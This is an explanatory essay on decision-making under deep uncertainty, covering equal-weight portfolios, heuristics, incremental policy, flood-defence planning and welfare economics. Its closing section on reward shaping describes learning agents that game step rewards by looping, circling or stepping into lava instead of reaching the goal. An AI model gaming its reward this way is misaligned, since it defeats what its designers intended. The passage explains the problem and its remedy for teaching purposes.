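S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, S₁ is that of equal division, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side is the investor's gain from optimising with perfect knowledge, and the right side is the loss from estimation. DeMiguel and colleagues took S* = 0.15 and S₁ = 0.12 as typical of the American stock market, which makes the left side 0.0081. M must then be at least 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,100 months, with 25 assets, and about 6,200 months with 50. The full calculation, in which the investor must also estimate the variances and correlations, gives similar figures of around 3,000 and 6,000 months.

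Gigerenzer turned the second figure into a popular story, which Collins quotes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In the story, the complex method needs 500 years to beat equal division with 50 funds, so investors can switch to it in the year 2500. Collins replies that the research behind the story is messier. The number of years depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio is than equal division. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal division has 0.20, DeMiguel and colleagues find that about 600 months (50 years) are enough for 50 assets.

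In further simulations, returns followed a simple, unchanging statistical model. When the simulated assets resembled American stocks and there were 25 or more of them, Markowitz's method still did worse than equal division after 6,000 months of data. When there were only ten assets and their individual returns varied much more, 360 months were enough for it to do better. Optimising therefore works better than equal division when there are few assets, a lot of data and much to gain.

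Nothing unforeseen can happen in these simulations. The investor knows which assets exist and what kind of process generates their returns, and is missing only some of the numbers. Equal division can therefore beat optimisation in what is nearly a small world, so its success in the market doesn't show that it works well when something happens that nobody had considered.

### What the defenders of optimisation reply

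Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington answered this line of research in 2010. They argued that optimisers had done badly because researchers gave them poor forecasts, taken from short runs of past returns. When they used simple, plausible expectations instead, optimised portfolios did better than equal division on data not used to choose them. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeat the argument in *In Defense of Optimization* without a new test. They write on the website of State Street, a financial firm where Turkington heads a research group that Kritzman helped to found, so they have an interest in the answer.

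Kritzman and colleagues say the research they criticise extrapolated from five years of returns. The main results of the 1/N study by DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years. Results were similar in a draft of the study that used five, and only slightly better when the investor kept all past data. But the two sides agree on some points. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that most of the damage came from estimating expected returns, and they recommended better forecasts. They used equal division as a benchmark and said explicitly that they were not recommending it as an investment strategy.

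Whether an investor should optimise then depends on whether they can forecast. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from Markowitz's approach. Such an investor also benefits from considering more assets, whereas in the earlier result more assets made things worse. But the finding is of little use to investors who don't know whether they have that ability.

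In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study with returns up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Other strategies achieved a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 comparisons, compared with five in the original. Twelve of the 19 were in the two datasets that group companies by size and book-to-market value. Gelmini and Uberti think the greater volatility of recent markets explains the increase. When they let the investor use all the data available at each date, Markowitz's basic method did significantly better than equal division in three of the six datasets. But no strategy won consistently across all datasets and measures.

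With so many strategies and so few datasets, some strategies will win by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish those. To guard against this, Bowei Li proposes judging each strategy on its combined results across many datasets. Li compares equal division with 13 rules that other researchers had claimed were better.

### Optimal for which problem?

In *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue that the words "rational" and "optimal" can mislead in large worlds. A manufacturer who wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use geometry to find the best can, and can safely call it optimal. An engineer designing a flight control system can't safely say the same of a design, because nobody knows all the conditions the aircraft will meet. The engineer can find the best design for a model of those conditions,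 but it may not be the best design for the aircraft. Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that this kind of ignorance casts doubt on whether an optimal answer exists at all.

The portfolio study illustrates the milder part of this claim. Holding 635% of one asset is the best solution to the problem as estimated, but it would be terrible in practice, and an investor who knew how unreliable the estimates were would be foolish to do it. But this is an argument against treating estimates as exact, and a good statistician can allow for their uncertainty and still optimise.

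Parpart and colleagues take the statistician's side. They show that tallying is an extreme form of Bayesian inference. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses a weight w for each clue to minimise

Σ (actual − predicted)² + θ × Σ w²

When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. A larger θ represents a stronger prior belief that the weights are near zero, so the data influence them less. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person knows which way each clue points. For example, a better league position can only make a team more likely to win. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but become equal. Predicting a winner depends only on which side the weighted clues favour, so with equal weights it amounts to counting the clues on each side.

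Take-the-best can be derived from a prior that suppresses the overlap between clues, combined with an instruction to follow whichever clue gives the strongest signal. If the instruction is to count signals instead, the same prior leads to tallying, so the prior alone doesn't account for take-the-best.

Models with priors of medium strength lie between ordinary regression and tallying. Parpart and colleagues tested these models on 20 datasets from earlier research on heuristics, and in every one some intermediate model predicted better than either extreme. They conclude that heuristics do well because their assumptions are roughly right, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. Likewise, after four weeks at the café, the halfway prediction was better than either average.

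However, Parpart and colleagues helped the models by taking the direction of each clue from the full dataset, including the cases the models had to predict. Even ordinary regression then did better than tallying. In other simulations, where the methods had to learn the directions from the training data, the heuristics sometimes did better than regression, as in earlier research, but intermediate models still did best.

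Even when a better model can be shown to exist, the decision-maker may not be able to pick it. For the café owner, the best mixture depends on how much the weekdays really differ. Parpart and colleagues say that a Bayesian model always balances prior and data correctly, provided it is specified correctly. In a large world, nobody can check whether it is.

The portfolio study shows what can happen without that guarantee. One of its 14 models, the Bayes-Stein portfolio, moves each asset's estimated return part of the way towards a common value, as a prior of medium strength would. It moved the estimates between 31% and 66% of the way, depending on the dataset. In the draft's results, this portfolio still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division in all but one of the reported datasets. A stronger prior might have done better, but the investor had no reliable way to know that beforehand.

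### Knowing which rule to use

Choosing a rule is also a decision in a large world, because no one can list every situation in which they might use it. But people can get some evidence by testing several rules on past cases they did not use to set the rules up, as the researchers did with houses and portfolios. The café owner could use the first eight weeks of sales to make each kind of prediction for the ninth, then compare the errors. This works best for decisions that come up often. Even then, someone who tries many rules on a few cases should expect one to look good by chance.

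A person can also check whether conditions favour a simple rule without knowing every state of the world. The café owner can compare the number of averages to estimate with the number of days on record, and an investor can compare the number of assets with the number of months. A simple rule is probably safer when there is little data for each estimate and the options seem alike. If the record is long and the options clearly differ, ignoring those differences is likely to lose a lot of money.

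People may learn which rule to use from experience with many problems. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how people discover different heuristics. "Meta-learned" means the learner uses earlier problems to improve how it tackles new ones. But a rule learned this way is suited to the kinds of problem the learner has already met.

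All this evidence comes from the past, so it is weakest for unforeseen changes, which are the main difficulty in a large world. The house-price test measured how well take-the-best predicts other pairs from the same 22 houses, but not how well it would predict if a new railway station made location matter more than living space. A simple rule can fail badly after such a change, especially if it relies on one clue.

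In some cases, though, a person can limit the damage without predicting anything. An investor who divides money equally will always get the average return of the chosen assets. In the earlier example, if the first asset loses 20% and the second doesn't change, an investor with half in each loses 10%. An investor with 635% in the first and −535% in the second loses 127%, more than all their money. The first investor could have worked out beforehand that a 20% fall in one asset would mean a 10% loss overall, without knowing what might cause the fall.

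But equal division gives no protection if all the assets fall together. It also depends on how the investor lists the assets. If a list has ten industries and the investor splits one into two, that industry's share rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%, although nothing about the industry has changed. The principle of insufficient reason has the same weakness, and a person who divides equally still needs a good reason for choosing those categories.

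## How do planners choose when no forecast can be trusted?

A planner who builds a sea wall or a railway has to live with it for decades, whereas an investor who divides money equally can change the split next month. The planner usually has few similar cases to learn from and is choosing for other people as well.

A forecast can be useful without being precise. Bradley's *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* describes a scale that climate researchers use to match a forecast's precision to the evidence. At best, experts can give a probability for every possible rise in sea level by 2100. If the evidence doesn't support that, they may still be able to give upper and lower limits, the rough size of the rise, or only its direction. Bradley warns that precise probabilities tempt planners to look for the best possible plan, which may fail if the probabilities are wrong. When the uncertainty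 is severe, he thinks reasoning may only rule out some options and leave the planner to choose among the rest.

### Small steps and corrections

One way to rely less on forecasts is to change only a little at a time. The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, described an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The textbook method would be to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then outline every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and work out which one achieves the most. This resembles filling in Savage's table, and Lindblom thought it practicable only for very simple problems. His alternative, usually called incrementalism, goes like this:

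1. Start from the present policy and pick a few options that differ from it slightly.
2. Compare the options only where they differ.
3. Adopt one and watch what happens.
4. Treat whatever goes wrong as the next problem, and start again.

The administrator only has to choose between two actual policies, one with slightly more unemployment and slightly less inflation than the other. This choice never requires deciding how much unemployment a point of inflation is worth in general. The University of Utah's student summary, *Muddling Through*, describes choosing goals and analysing policies as "closely intertwined" in this method.

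Lindblom knew that incrementalism leaves out important outcomes, options and values. He relied partly on other agencies and interest groups to object when a policy hurt something they cared about. He also relied on the official's memory of earlier steps. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* gives the example of urban traffic control, where an official who has followed every change knows things an outsider doesn't, so each may find the other's reasoning puzzling.

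Small steps are attractive in a large world. If a new policy differs little from the old one, most of what people have learned about the old one still applies, and a surprise is likely to be small enough to correct. Lindblom also argued in 1979 that small steps taken in quick succession could change more than an occasional large reform.

In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) tested these claims with a formal model. He found that repeated attempts at a problem help, as does having several decision-makers work on it, if policies in different areas don't conflict or conflict only in certain ways. To see why, suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of producing an improvement, and officials can recognise an improvement and discard everything else. Five attempts then have about an 83% chance of producing at least one improvement (1 − 0.7⁵), and three offices that each try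 once have about a 66% chance between them.

But Bendor also found that other realistic kinds of conflict make both claims false. For example, a roads department widens a street, which it counts as a gain of 3, although residents lose 4. The housing department then narrows the street, which it counts as a gain of 4, although drivers lose 3. Each department can recognise an improvement by its own standard, but more attempts don't help because the two can keep undoing each other's work for ever.

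Searching close to the present policy did worst in Bendor's analysis, and he found that its supposed advantages fail in many plausible settings. Such a search can fail when the route to a better policy passes through worse ones. Suppose a town runs four buses an hour, for a net benefit of 50. A fifth bus lowers the benefit to 46, because it costs money and attracts few passengers. With twelve buses an hour, people would stop looking at timetables and sell their cars, and the benefit would be 80. A council that adds one bus, sees the benefit fall and goes back to four won't discover this.

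Governments don't always take small steps. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) simulated incremental decision-making and found that the results did not match actual changes in budgets. A model in which officials underreact to most information and overreact to some of it fitted better. This is evidence that incrementalism describes governments poorly, but it may still be good advice for them.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, later concluded that the full method had almost disappeared as a strategy while its parts were thriving, especially in computer science and operations research, where people often combine small steps with optimisation. Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, reports Bendor's hypothetical example of a hospital whose patients miss their appointments. A team takes a small step by testing reminders, and finds that one sent 24 hours ahead works better than one sent 72 hours ahead.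 It also borrows the idea of drop-in childcare from exercise clubs, which nobody would reach by adjusting the reminders.

### What waiting is worth

Small steps work only if the planner can correct them. When a step is irreversible, such as draining a wetland, the planner has to think it through beforehand or put off the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on waiting, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year.

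Suppose a council owns a wetland. Developing it now earns 10 straight away. Later the development will either earn another 20 or cost 30 in flood damage, with equal chance. The expected result is

10 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = 5

Leaving the wetland alone for good earns 0, so a council that considers only these two options will develop it. But the council could also wait until it knows whether flooding will be a problem. It then gives up the first 10 and develops only in the good case, which gives

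0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

Waiting is therefore better by 5, and all of its value comes from learning. If the council waited and learned nothing, developing would then have an expected result of −5, so the council would leave the land alone and earn 0. Waiting is worthwhile, then, only if the information is more likely than not to arrive.

The council collects the 20 in the good case whether it develops now or waits, so it doesn't need to know that figure to choose between them. Waiting costs 10 and avoids a loss of 30, so if the information is sure to arrive, waiting is better whenever the chance of the loss is above one third. The council still needs a figure for the loss and a rough idea of its probability, and it has neither if the harm is something nobody has thought of.

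A weaker argument for keeping the wetland doesn't require a list of outcomes. The builder in the earlier example could not say whether an unforeseen result of the contract would be good or bad, so a column for "something else" was no help. A council that has kept its wetland doesn't need to predict this, because it can still develop the land if the surprise is good and decline if it is bad. A council that has already built must accept the surprise either way.

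The argument for waiting assumes that the other options stay open, and often they don't. The developer may go elsewhere, or families may leave a town that has too few houses. If every choice closes something off, the council can't decide by counting the options that remain, because the count depends on how it lists them. It has to judge whether the freedom to respond is worth the known loss from waiting, here 10. The argument is strongest when waiting loses little and the alternative can't be undone.

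### Comparing plans by regret

In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out robust decision making, a method for decisions that can't wait. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best plan for it.

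The usual measure of failure is regret, which goes back to Savage's work in the early 1950s. A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and that of the best available plan for that future. The table shows total costs for a town that needs a sea wall, in millions and including flood damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
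|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 (0) | 50 (0) | 120 (45) | 45 |
| High wall | 70 (50) | 70 (20) | 75 (0) | 50 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 30 (10) | 60 (10) | 85 (10) | 10 |

Suppose the planners begin with the low wall and test it thousands of times in a computer model, varying the rise in sea level, the strength of storms, the price of concrete and anything else they are unsure of. They then look for what the failures have in common, and find that nearly all of them involve a fast rise in sea level. So they revise the plan by giving the low wall foundations wide enough to carry a higher one later. The revised plan costs 10 more than the best plan in each of the three futures. A planner who looked only at the worst cost, as maxmin requires, would build the high wall, because it never costs more than 75.

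The planners have not needed a probability so far, but they can work out how likely a fast rise would have to be to justify the wide foundations. Compared with the plain low wall, the foundations cost 10 more in the first two futures and save 35 in the third, the fast rise. They therefore reduce the expected cost if the chance of a fast rise is above 10/45, or about 22%. Experts may agree that the chance is above 22% even if they cannot agree on an exact figure.

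Lempert and his colleagues used the method to study how to combine economic growth with less pollution over the coming century. Policies fixed at the start failed badly in many of their simulated futures. A policy that set a near-term target but relaxed it if the cost proved too high did well in a much wider range of them.

When planners compare plans by their largest regret, adding a plan nobody will choose can change which plan comes out best. Suppose someone suggests moving the seafront district uphill. This would cost 120, or 20 if the sea rises fast, because a national grant would then cover the rest. The lowest possible cost in that third future is now 20 instead of 75. The largest regret becomes 65 for the wide foundations, 55 for the high wall and 100 for moving the district, so the high wall comes out best. In a large world, planners can't be sure they have thought of every option,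 so they can't be sure of the regrets they calculate. It is safer to use regret to find a plan's weak points than to choose a plan just because its largest regret is the lowest.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

The wide foundations are only useful if somebody raises the wall in time. Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, built a planning method around this in 2013, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. It is known as dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and works roughly as follows:

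1. For each possible measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting their goals. A low wall might fail once the sea has risen by 50 cm.
2. They estimate when those conditions could arrive. It may be 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another.
3. They draw a map of routes, which shows the measures that could follow each one and the measures it would rule out.
4. They choose the first steps, and keep the later routes open.
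5. They decide now what to monitor and which readings will prompt a change of route.

Fixing the signals beforehand makes it harder for a later council to explain away bad news to avoid the expense of acting on it. But the planners have to allow for how long a response takes. If the wall can cope with a rise of 50 cm, the sea rises by 1 cm a year and raising the wall takes 15 years, work must start when the sea has risen by 35 cm. If the sea then begins to rise by 2 cm a year, work must start at 20 cm, because a council that waits until 35 cm will have only seven and a half years to raise the wall.

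The signal therefore has to include both the level and how fast it is rising, and someone still has to forecast the next 15 years. That is easier than forecasting the next 80, but people often control systems poorly when the response is delayed, even if they can see the readings.

### The Thames and the Colorado

London's flood defences are the best-known example of this approach. They consist of the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, together with smaller barriers, pumping stations and 350 km of walls and embankments. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), they protect 1.42 million people and property worth £321 billion. Under a plan the British government approved in 2012, the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and the number of people on the floodplain, and uses the results to adjust the dates of major works.

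The ten-year review showed that this could work in practice. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives its main finding on the sea, which was that levels in the estuary were rising and could be as much as 1.15 metres higher by 2100 in the higher climate scenario. The agency then changed two of the main dates:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
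|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade in place | 2070 | 2070 |

London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the 2070 date stayed because the sea had risen at the rate expected in the 2012 plan. Planners moved up the date for raising the upstream walls largely because the Barrier had to close so often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable, and that they also disrupt shipping and harm water quality. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. When it announced the update, the agency also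 cited newer climate models, which showed a greater risk of flooding.

The Environment Agency has kept every option for the Thames Barrier open. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* confirms that planners must now choose by 2040, which leaves them 30 years to build. They also build flexibility into smaller works. Under the agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, riverside developers may build defences that can be raised later.

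Whether the dates are early enough is disputed. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a press feature, counts four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. Some of these were to make room for floodwater coming down the river, rather than to keep out the sea. Ivan Haigh, an oceanographer, says in the feature that if closures continue at this rate, the Barrier will reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035. He is fairly confident it can last until 2050 or 2060, still short of 2070, if operators stop closing it for river floods, forecast tides more accurately and raise London's walls. The agency replies that the plan already covers a range of possible climates and that it will look at the options again before its next full review in 2030. In August 2026, it added a summary of a 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page.

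Planners on the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states and Mexico, have also chosen in advance the signals that trigger action. In 2007 the US Department of the Interior tied water deliveries to the projected level of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir. If the level falls to 1,075 feet above sea level, Arizona and Nevada together lose 333,000 acre-feet a year, and the cut rises to 417,000 below 1,050 feet and to 500,000 below 1,025. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The terms were public before the water ran short. The department declared the first shortage in August 2021, and the cuts took effect the following year.

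The cuts were too small, however. The states had already agreed in 2019 to further reductions, starting at a higher lake level. RAND analysts had applied robust decision making to the river for a federal study published in 2012. They found that Lake Mead was in danger of falling below 1,000 feet mainly in futures where the river's average flow dropped below about 15 million acre-feet a year and which also included an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Since 2000 the flow has averaged between 12 and 13 million. The analysts had correctly identified the weakness, but this did not by itself get the states to agree on who should use less water.

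### Who writes the list of futures?

The main objection to these methods is that analysts still decide which futures to examine. A model may run ten thousand times, but each run only varies things that someone put into it. If the model of the sea wall leaves out burrowing animals, the simulated wall will never fail because of them. Planners may then trust a plan more than they should because it has survived so many tests. In the terms used earlier, the methods deal well with ambiguity but don't remove unawareness.

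Defenders of robust decision making reply that the simulations are meant to expose a plan's assumptions, not to cover everything that could happen. People who dislike a plan can add futures they think will make it fail, so the list draws on more than one person's imagination. Monitoring also helps, because a planner can respond to a leaking wall before anyone knows the cause.

This reply works well for harm that builds up slowly in something people measure, but much less well for sudden harm or harm in something nobody thought to monitor. The Thames record cannot settle the matter, because nothing that happened there was strictly unforeseen. Planners expected the sea to rise and chose to monitor it. The reviews show that an organisation can correct its dates when it has the right indicators, but not how it would cope with the wrong ones. Bradley is similarly modest about climate decisions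 in general, which he thinks are difficult in a way that no decision rule can remove.

### When people don't yet know what they want

Every method so far assumes that the planner can tell a good result from a bad one. The sea-wall table, for example, measures results in money. Economists usually judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences, which works best if those preferences are consistent and don't depend on the policy. But a new tram line changes where people live, how they travel and, after some years, what they like.

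Lecouteux (2021), in *Welfare economics in large worlds*, uses Savage's distinction between small and large worlds to sort economists' answers into four approaches, which he calls welfarist, behaviourist, constitutional and procedural. The approaches differ over whether people actually choose so as to satisfy their preferences, and over whether satisfying preferences is the right goal. He argues that they are complementary, and that the choice between them should depend on the kind of uncertainty and on how much the theorist knows compared with the person choosing.

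A food inspector who knows about salmonella can reasonably treat an order of raw eggs as a mistake if the customer has never heard of it. But if neither the planner nor the residents can foresee life with a tram line, the planner knows no more about the consequences than they do, and so can't call anyone's choice a mistake on those grounds.

In the chapter *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, Lecouteux (2021) discusses Octave, a man who is overweight because of his eating habits. Many behavioural economists would try to help Octave get what he truly wants, meaning what he would choose with complete information, unlimited powers of thought and full self-control. Lecouteux objects that nobody can carry out this reasoning, so nobody can check its result. Octave might care most about spontaneity and keep eating inconsistently however clearly he thought. The objection is stronger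 in a large world, because nobody knows what complete information would contain.

The economist Robert Sugden proposes that planners should aim at opportunity instead. He considers institutions good if they let people satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have, even inconsistent ones. The argument for keeping the wetland then also applies to other people's choices, since a planner can widen residents' options without predicting which ones they will take. Sugden shows that competitive markets do well by this standard because, in equilibrium, nobody's set of opportunities can grow without someone else's shrinking.

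Lecouteux doubts that opportunity is always enough, because it ignores how people came to have their preferences. His example is Octavia, who keeps strictly to a healthy diet and lives in a society that despises fat people, especially fat women. A behavioural economist would find nothing wrong with her choices. Lecouteux would ask whether Octavia would accept this social influence if she became aware of it. If she wouldn't, her preferences are not fully her own, even though they are consistent and she can satisfy them. He calls this kind of control over how one's preferences form "autonomy". In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) develop a related standard, consumer autonomy, which is a weaker version of the principle that people should get what they choose. They want it to allow for people's errors without letting a theorist define in advance what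 is good for them.

These ideas are harder to apply to large projects. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that solutions that work for small interventions, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria, do not work for large ones. Octavia can at least compare herself with people who grew up elsewhere. Thirty years after a town builds its tram line, most residents will have formed their habits around it, and if they say they like it, that is partly because the planners built it. By Lecouteux's standard, the planners should tell residents how the line is likely to change their habits, and ask them again once it has. Asking again is useful only if the town can still alter the line.

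## When does step-by-step feedback produce the behaviour its giver wants?

People who want to change behaviour often respond to each step instead of waiting for the final result. A café owner can praise a new cook for each step done well in making an omelette, and a programmer can give a learning program points for each move in the right direction. This feedback is useful when final results come too late or too rarely to learn from. But whoever gives it has to decide how much to reward each step, and the learner may find a way to earn the praise or points without ever producing the result.

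### Rewards, returns and values

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a problem with many steps as a Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about a well-known paper of the same name, lists its five parts:

- A set of states. Here a state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its square on a board. Savage's states describe the whole world.
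- A set of actions.
- The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- A reward, which is a number attached to each move.
- A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The return is the sum of all the rewards, with each one discounted according to how late it comes:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there onwards, and it depends on the policy the agent follows.

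Some agents maximise the return, and others maximise only the next reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can have a reward of 2 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 now and 5 on the next step. An agent that maximises only the next reward takes the first option, while one that maximises the return takes the second, because its return is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 rather than 2.

A Markov decision process is a small world because it lists every state and action. The failures below can therefore occur even when the designer has left nothing out.

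### Walking back and forth

Suppose an agent stands two squares from a goal. It gets 1 for each step towards the goal, 0 for each step away, and another 3 on arrival, when the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Compare two policies:

- Going straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6.
- Stepping forward and back for ever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

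The designer meant the 1s as encouragement, but a far-sighted agent earns more reward by never reaching the goal. An agent that looks only at the next reward does what the designer wants. It prefers 1 to 0 on the first step and 4 to 0 on the second, so it walks straight to the goal. Never reaching the goal becomes the better choice when the discount factor rises above about 0.88.

A bigger prize can solve the problem. If the agent gets 4 on arrival instead of 3, going straight returns 5.5. But if the discount factor is 0.99, the loop returns about 50, and the prize has to be about 49. A designer who doesn't know how much the agent cares about the future can't tell how big to make the prize. Klassen's version has no discounting, so no prize is big enough. The agent loses 1 on every step and earns 3 for each step in the right direction, so it gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and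 it can repeat this without limit.

Subtracting 1 for each step in the wrong direction works better. With the original prize, the loop then returns only 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, discovered by accident that they needed to penalise a program for moving away from its goal. They wanted the program to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning some reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

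The matching penalty isn't always obvious. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win, but punishing it for losing contact would discourage passing and shooting.

### Feedback that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form of feedback that avoids these loops. The designer first gives every state a number called its potential, Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets this extra reward on top of the original one:

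F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses the same amount if it comes back down.

Ng and colleagues proved that this extra feedback never changes which policies are best. Every policy that is best with it is also best without it, and the other way round. To see why, add up the feedback over three steps that take the agent from state 0 to state 3:

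(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent goes on forever, discounting shrinks the term for the latest state to zero. If the task ends, the designer removes that term by setting the final state's potential to zero. Only −Φ₀ is left, which depends only on where the agent started. It changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same.

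In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The agent still gets 3 on arrival, but the designer replaces the old rewards for each step with these:

| Move | Extra feedback |
|---|---|
| From two squares away to one | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| From one square away to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| From one square away back to two | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |

Going straight to the goal earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2 in extra feedback. Stepping back and forth earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 on each round trip, and also 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2 in all. The totals therefore differ only by the prize, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to an agent that goes straight. Its total is 4.7, compared with 2 for an agent that steps back and forth.

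Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra feedback without this form changes the best policy in some problems. A designer who knows the problem well may be able to tell that another scheme is harmless, as the penalty of 1 was above, but one who doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another can be sure only of the potential-based form.

This makes the theorem unusually helpful in a large world, but it guarantees only that potential-based feedback won't change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken. If the café owner's bonus for fast omelettes encourages the cook to skip the saucer, potential-based feedback about the steps of making an omelette will leave that incentive in place.

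### What the designer has to know

Feedback that can't change the best policy may still be useless for finding it. Several common learning methods start with an estimate of the return from each action and correct it with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that adding potential-based feedback has the same effect on these methods as using the potentials as their first estimates. In effect, the designer gives the agent a first guess, much like a prior, which experience then corrects. A good guess speeds up learning, but a bad one can slow it down because the agent has to correct it.

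Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and 20% of its attempted moves went in a random direction. The potential was minus the number of squares left to cross, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. The agent learned faster with this potential, and even half the potential helped. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the corner, and the potential depended on how many it had. If they estimated the whole route at 40 steps, the potential was −36 with no flags and −20 with two. They could make a good guess in both cases because they understood the task.

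A guess that ignores something important can be worse than none. Designers of navigation tasks usually base the potential on the straight-line distance to the goal, which, according to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), can lead an agent towards a wall. Suppose the goal is one square away on the other side of a wall, and the way round takes five steps. Each push against the wall leaves the agent where it is and earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, while the first step away from the wall earns −0.8. An agent that looks only at the next reward will therefore push against the wall for ever. An agent that maximises the return will still go round, because pushing for ever returns 1, while going round returns the same 1 plus a discounted prize of 0.9⁴ × 3 ≈ 1.97.

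The zero potential at the end of a task can mislead a short-sighted agent too. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* also examines agents that can end a task by falling into lava. If an agent three squares from the goal steps into lava, its potential rises from −3 to 0, so it gets 3 in extra feedback. A step towards the goal gets only 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore choose the lava, even though both routes earn 3 in extra feedback over the whole task and only the route to the goal leads to the prize.

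There is one potential that guides even this agent perfectly, which is the true value of each state under the best policy. With a prize of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 3 from one square away, 2.7 from two and 2.43 from three. If the designer uses these as potentials, the total reward for each step is as follows:

| Step | Total reward |
|---|---|
| From two squares away to one | 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0 |
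| From one square away to the goal | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = 0 |
| From two squares away to three | 0.9 × 2.43 − 2.7 = −0.51 |
| From one square away to two | 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57 |

With this potential, every correct step scores 0, and every mistake scores below 0 by exactly the amount of long-run reward it loses. Klassen remarks that this would make learning easy. But a designer can calculate the potential only by first solving the whole problem, and would then have little need for the agent to learn.

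Step-by-step rewards can sometimes work without exact values. In an open corridor, a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal is enough to lead a short-sighted agent there. But in every state the agent reaches, the highest reward must go to a step that is best in the long run. A designer in a large world can't check this because they can't list the states.

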